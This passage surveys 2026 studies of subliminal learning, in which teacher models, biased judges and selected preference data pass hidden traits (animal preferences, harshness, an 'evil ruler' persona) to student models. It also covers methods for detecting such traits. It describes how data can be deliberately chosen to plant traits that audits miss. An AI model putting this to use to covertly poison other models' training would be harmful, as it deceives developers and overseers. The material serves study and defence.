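It also covers only a single training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a full training run, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same parameters and trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It still classified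 55% of digits correctly on average, when guessing would give 10%.

On 78% of the steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit classification. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

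The teacher's distance from the shared starting point also matters. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students did better as this distance grew, until the approximation behind the theorem became too inaccurate and the students did worse.

The owl experiment doesn't quite fit the theorem, because its teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a prompt about owls shifts the model's internal activity in a certain direction, and that training on the resulting text builds a similar shift into the student.

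### A judge that only chooses between the student's answers

A teacher that writes number sequences controls every digit of the student's training data. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues' *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), the student wrote the sequences itself, and a biased judge only chose among them. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5 7B.

For each prompt, the student wrote five continuations of a number sequence. The judge then processed each one twice, once with a system prompt that told it to love cats, for example, and once with a neutral prompt. The score of a continuation was

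Δs = log-probability with the cat prompt − log-probability with the neutral prompt

The continuation with the highest score became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer.

The subtraction can change which sequence the judge chooses. Suppose sequence X has a log-probability of −39.8 with the cat prompt and −40.0 with the neutral one, while sequence Y has −30.1 and −30.0. A judge that used only the cat prompt would choose Y, which is much more probable under both prompts. After subtraction, X scores +0.2 and Y scores −0.1, so the judge chooses X. The labels therefore isolate the effect of the cat prompt, which would otherwise be a small part of the judge's preferences. A developer who used an ordinary judge wouldn't perform this subtraction.

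Magistrali and colleagues trained one student on the original labels (the normal condition) and another with the preferred and rejected answers exchanged (the swapped condition). They trained a control student on choices made with only the neutral prompt. If the labels carry the trait, the normal student should show a stronger preference for cats than the control, and the swapped student should show a weaker one.

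They measured preference by the probability each student gave to the target animal in multiple-choice questions with five options. The table shows shifts relative to the control after DPO, next to the shift when a biased teacher wrote the numbers:

| Target animal | Teacher writes the numbers | Judge chooses, normal | Judge chooses, swapped | Normal minus swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.52 | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
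| Lion | +1.40 | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +4.64 | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

All six shifts after DPO go in the expected direction, though those for pandas are very small. The last column isn't comparable with the first, because it adds together the sizes of two opposite shifts. The normal condition alone had a slightly smaller effect than the teacher's text for cats, a much larger one for lions and almost none for pandas. SFT on the preferred answers had weaker effects, with a gap of 1.2 to 2.3 between the normal and swapped students.

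The researchers then repeated the procedure, with the trained students writing new numbers for the judge. For all three animals, the gap between conditions grew with SFT but shrank with DPO. Their summary that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds is therefore true only for SFT.

Each comparison could carry up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, because the judge picks a best and a worst from five answers and there are 20 ways to do that. The paper's figure of one bit per comparison counts only the label, not the judge's choice of which two answers to pair.

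The results were much less clear with a more ordinary judge. In this version, the student wrote two answers and the judge named the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". If this had passed on the trait, the normal student should have preferred the target animal more strongly than the swapped student on most questions. It did so on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. No effect would give about 50%, so the labels seem to have moved the students in the wrong direction. A judge that had already acquired the trait through training did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. This is weak evidence that ordinary written verdicts pass on a hidden trait.

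### A judge that only gives scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the neutral judge and the selected pairs. Their students learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the student makes several attempts at the same prompt and each attempt gets a score. Here there were eight attempts. GRPO standardizes the scores within the group:

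A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

For example, suppose the eight scores are −48, −46, −46, −46, −45, −45, −43 and −41. Their average is −45 and their standard deviation is 2, so the standardized scores are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Training makes the last two attempts more likely and the first four less likely. Adding 100 to every score or doubling the gaps between them would leave the standardized scores unchanged, so the student learns only from how its attempts compare with one another.

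The students, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, made to favour one animal by either a system prompt or extra training. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave to that list. Kim and Choi call this standard reinforcement learning with a model as judge, but such judges normally grade quality. Magistrali and colleagues' results suggest that the difference could matter.

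Students change for many reasons during reinforcement learning, such as learning the required format, so Kim and Choi always trained them in pairs. Both students began with the same parameters and prompts. One had a judge that loved elephants, say, and the other a judge that loved tigers. The researchers measured each student's preference as

B = average of [ log P(elephant) − log P(tiger) ]

over 40 test items, and transfer as half the difference between the two students' changes in B:

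S = ½ · (change in B with the elephant judge − change in B with the tiger judge)

If B rises by 0.10 in the first student and 0.03 in the second, S is 0.035. The movement common to both students cancels out. This is essential because that shared movement varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the trait signal.

The experiment had 48 settings, which combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its trait, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers dropped two settings because the student too rarely wrote valid lists. They ran each of the others with 8 to 28 pairs of students and found transfer in 17, using a threshold at which about one finding in 20 should be false. In all 17, the shift was in the judge's direction. Transfer may still have occurred in the other 29 settings without the experiment detecting it.

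The effects were small. At S = 0.035, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differs between the students by a factor of e^(2 · 0.035), or about 1.07. If one student gave elephants and tigers 50% each, the other would give elephants about 51.7%. In settings with transfer, S ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08.

The students' actual answers mostly didn't change. Kim and Choi sampled answers from the trained students in 12 settings. The share that named the judge's animal changed in two, by less than one percentage point, and neither change remains significant after correcting for the 12 tests.

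### Where transfer succeeds or fails

Kim and Choi explain the mixed results by dividing the path from judge to answer into four stages: emission, absorption, transfer and behavior.

Emission, meaning that the judge's trait affects its scores, occurred in 45 of the 46 settings. For invented words, judges favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, judges preferred larger or smaller ones depending on their animal. Much of this preference remained in judges prompted to hate the animal, so it came largely from the animal's name rather than from affection.

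At the absorption stage, the strings that the judge favors have to be ones that change the student in the right way. For the first training step, the relation is approximately

change in S ≈ η · sum over the student's lists of d · k

Here d is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for a list, and k measures how closely learning to write that list is tied to preferring elephants over tigers. Suppose the elephant judge scores list X a little higher than the tiger judge does (d = 0.1) and list Y a little lower (d = −0.1). If k is 2 for X and −1 for Y, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the student moves towards preferring elephants. If k is −2 for X and 1 for Y, the sum is −0.3 and the same judge pushes the student towards preferring tigers. Which case applies depends on accidental connections inside the student, not on the trait.

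In the transfer stage, these small pushes must add up over 80 training steps, even though each student's writing changes. To check that the trait came from the scores, Kim and Choi split each score into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed. In both settings they tested, training on the average alone removed the transfer, while the students changed as much overall as before. The part that carried the trait made up only a few percent of the variation in the scores.

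Finally, a changed preference may not affect behavior. In one setting, the student's preference shifted twice as much as in another, but its sampled answers didn't change. This was because the student usually began its answer with the capitalized, singular form of the name, and the shift didn't extend to that form.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with one that loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. Of the 12 settings, each with 40 pairs of students, seven showed transfer at some point during training. Six showed it at the end of training, but in two of those the students had moved away from the judge's disposition.

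The largest effect was in Qwen3 students that wrote invented words. Those with a harsh judge became more likely to describe themselves as harsh than those with a gentle judge, by about 0.95 standard deviations. That figure measures how consistent the shift was across pairs of students, not how harsh they became. The description a student would choose changed on at most about one item in 100. The researchers didn't test whether the students treated anyone more harshly in conversation.

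The safety concern is that this disposition appears in neither the grading instructions nor the student's text. The effect on answers was slight, but the models were very small and trained for only 80 steps, so the result is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a long training run with a large model.

The tests most relevant to a stronger model judging a weaker one are those in which Kim and Choi replaced each student's judge with a model from the other family or, in some settings, with an 8-billion-parameter model from either the student's own family or the other. The new judges' traits still affected their scores, but they favored different lists. Transfer wasn't detectable in any of the 46 settings with a judge from the other family, or in any of the 16 combinations with the larger judges. So all the positive results come from judges that are modified copies of the student's own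 starting model.

### Do teacher and student need a common origin?

Evidence from 2026 conflicts on whether a trait can pass between models with different origins. Li and colleagues treat shared starting parameters as a requirement, but they tested this only in small networks like the digit classifier. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students copy the fine details of their teachers' internals rather than meaning, which would make transfer to an unrelated model unlikely.

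On the other side, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models that shared neither their starting parameters nor their training data. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models that exist in many versions, so that they could vary one thing at a time. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

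| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise among affected students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
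| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

"Initial parameters" here are the random numbers a model has before any training. Even the models in the second row have different parameters by the time one teaches the other, so the theorem applies only to the first row.

The low percentages are still far above chance. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. But the strongest effects between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the students' language ability. Most of the models also had only 160 million parameters.

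Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies alone can transmit some of the preference. They recorded how often a biased Pythia teacher began its answers with each number, then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's answers with random draws at those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, yet students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. With OLMo, they acquired only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the patterns that transmit traits probably differ between models.

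With on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores each word the student writes, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is less surprising because the training signal includes the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss, transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared.

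*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) directly compares students from two model families, using larger chat models. A Qwen2.5 7B teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on them named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. The study trained only one student per setting at this scale, but smaller runs showed the same gap.

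Hidden traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which biased teachers gave concise answers to open-ended requests. Even after a filter removed explicit mentions of the bias, training on the answers still transferred the bias between families such as Gemma and GPT. Words have much the same associations in every model, so a student can pick up a slight lean in vocabulary without having the teacher's parameters.

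Preference data can also pass on hidden traits. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with existing datasets of preferred and rejected answers. They gave a model a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and scored each answer by how much the prompt raised its log-probability, the same subtraction that Magistrali and colleagues used. They kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected answer's by the most. None of the data was in Spanish, but students trained on the selected pairs replied in Spanish. Students trained on other selections acquired a favorite animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

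Their explanation starts from the finding that a model's log-probabilities have a roughly simple structure:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Here r is an answer to prompt p under system prompt s, ψ turns the prompt and answer into a vector, and φ does the same for the system prompt. Nearly every answer has a small positive or negative correlation with the Spanish instruction, even if it has nothing to do with Spain. Selection keeps the pairs with a positive correlation, and their effects add up. Suppose each pair pushes the student 0.02 units towards Spanish and 1 unit at random. After 10,000 pairs, the pushes towards Spanish total 200 units, while the random pushes largely cancel, typically leaving about √10,000 = 100 units.

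*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports in its abstract that the selected data have the same effect on models with different architectures, though Jürß and Liò describe the transfer between model families as weak. The selection was deliberate, so the result shows what someone could do to a dataset, not how often the effect occurs by accident.

These results show that a common origin is very helpful for passing on a trait but not strictly necessary. Number sequences pass a trait strongly between copies of one model and faintly, if at all, between unrelated models. Text with ordinary meaning passes traits between unrelated models more easily. Nobody has yet shown that a judge's scores can pass a trait between different models.

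### Detecting a hidden trait

Cloud and colleagues failed to detect hidden traits by reading individual examples, but methods that examine a whole dataset do much better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) searches for the system prompt that makes the data most probable. As in SFT, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the teacher's, so in theory the best-fitting prompt is the one the teacher had. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the paper's method, SALVE, first finds a list of numerical vectors that works well in place of a prompt. It then has the model put those vectors into words and builds up a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that make the data most probable.

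Given datasets containing only numbers, SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other search methods never did, and an eighth succeeded in 7 runs. One recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". SALVE also recovered the guiding prompts behind the preference data that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected.

Sometimes it found the trait in data that hadn't affected the student. When Hu and colleagues changed how the student trained, for example by updating only the vectors that represent its vocabulary, the student acquired the trait. So a developer can't conclude that a dataset is clean just because one student trained on it seems normal.

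Jürß and Liò use a method for ordinary text that needs less computation. They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, subtract the vector of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt, and average the results over the dataset. Then they find the words in a large vocabulary that are closest to that average. The correlation between detected and actual topics was 0.83 when the unbiased model was a copy of the teacher. It fell to 0.46 with other models, which a developer who didn't know the teacher would have to use. The method confused New York with the United Kingdom and Reagan with Stalin, and it can't tell whether a dataset favors or opposes its topic. Every dataset in the test was fully biased, whereas a real one might contain only a small share of biased text.

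A developer can also inspect the student, but only after training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its parameters alone.

None of these three methods examines a judge's scores during reinforcement learning. In that setting, the student writes the text, and the trait accounts for only a small part of the scores, so an audit of the judge's average behavior would probably miss it. Kim and Choi suggest testing the judge before training. A developer would collect some of the student's attempts, have the judge score them once with a disposition such as harshness and once with its opposite, and check whether the lists it favors would move the student. In their experiments with dispositions, this test correctly identified three settings with no transfer and predicted which way the student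 would first move in the other nine, though two of those later reversed direction. The test also covers only dispositions that the developer thinks to name.
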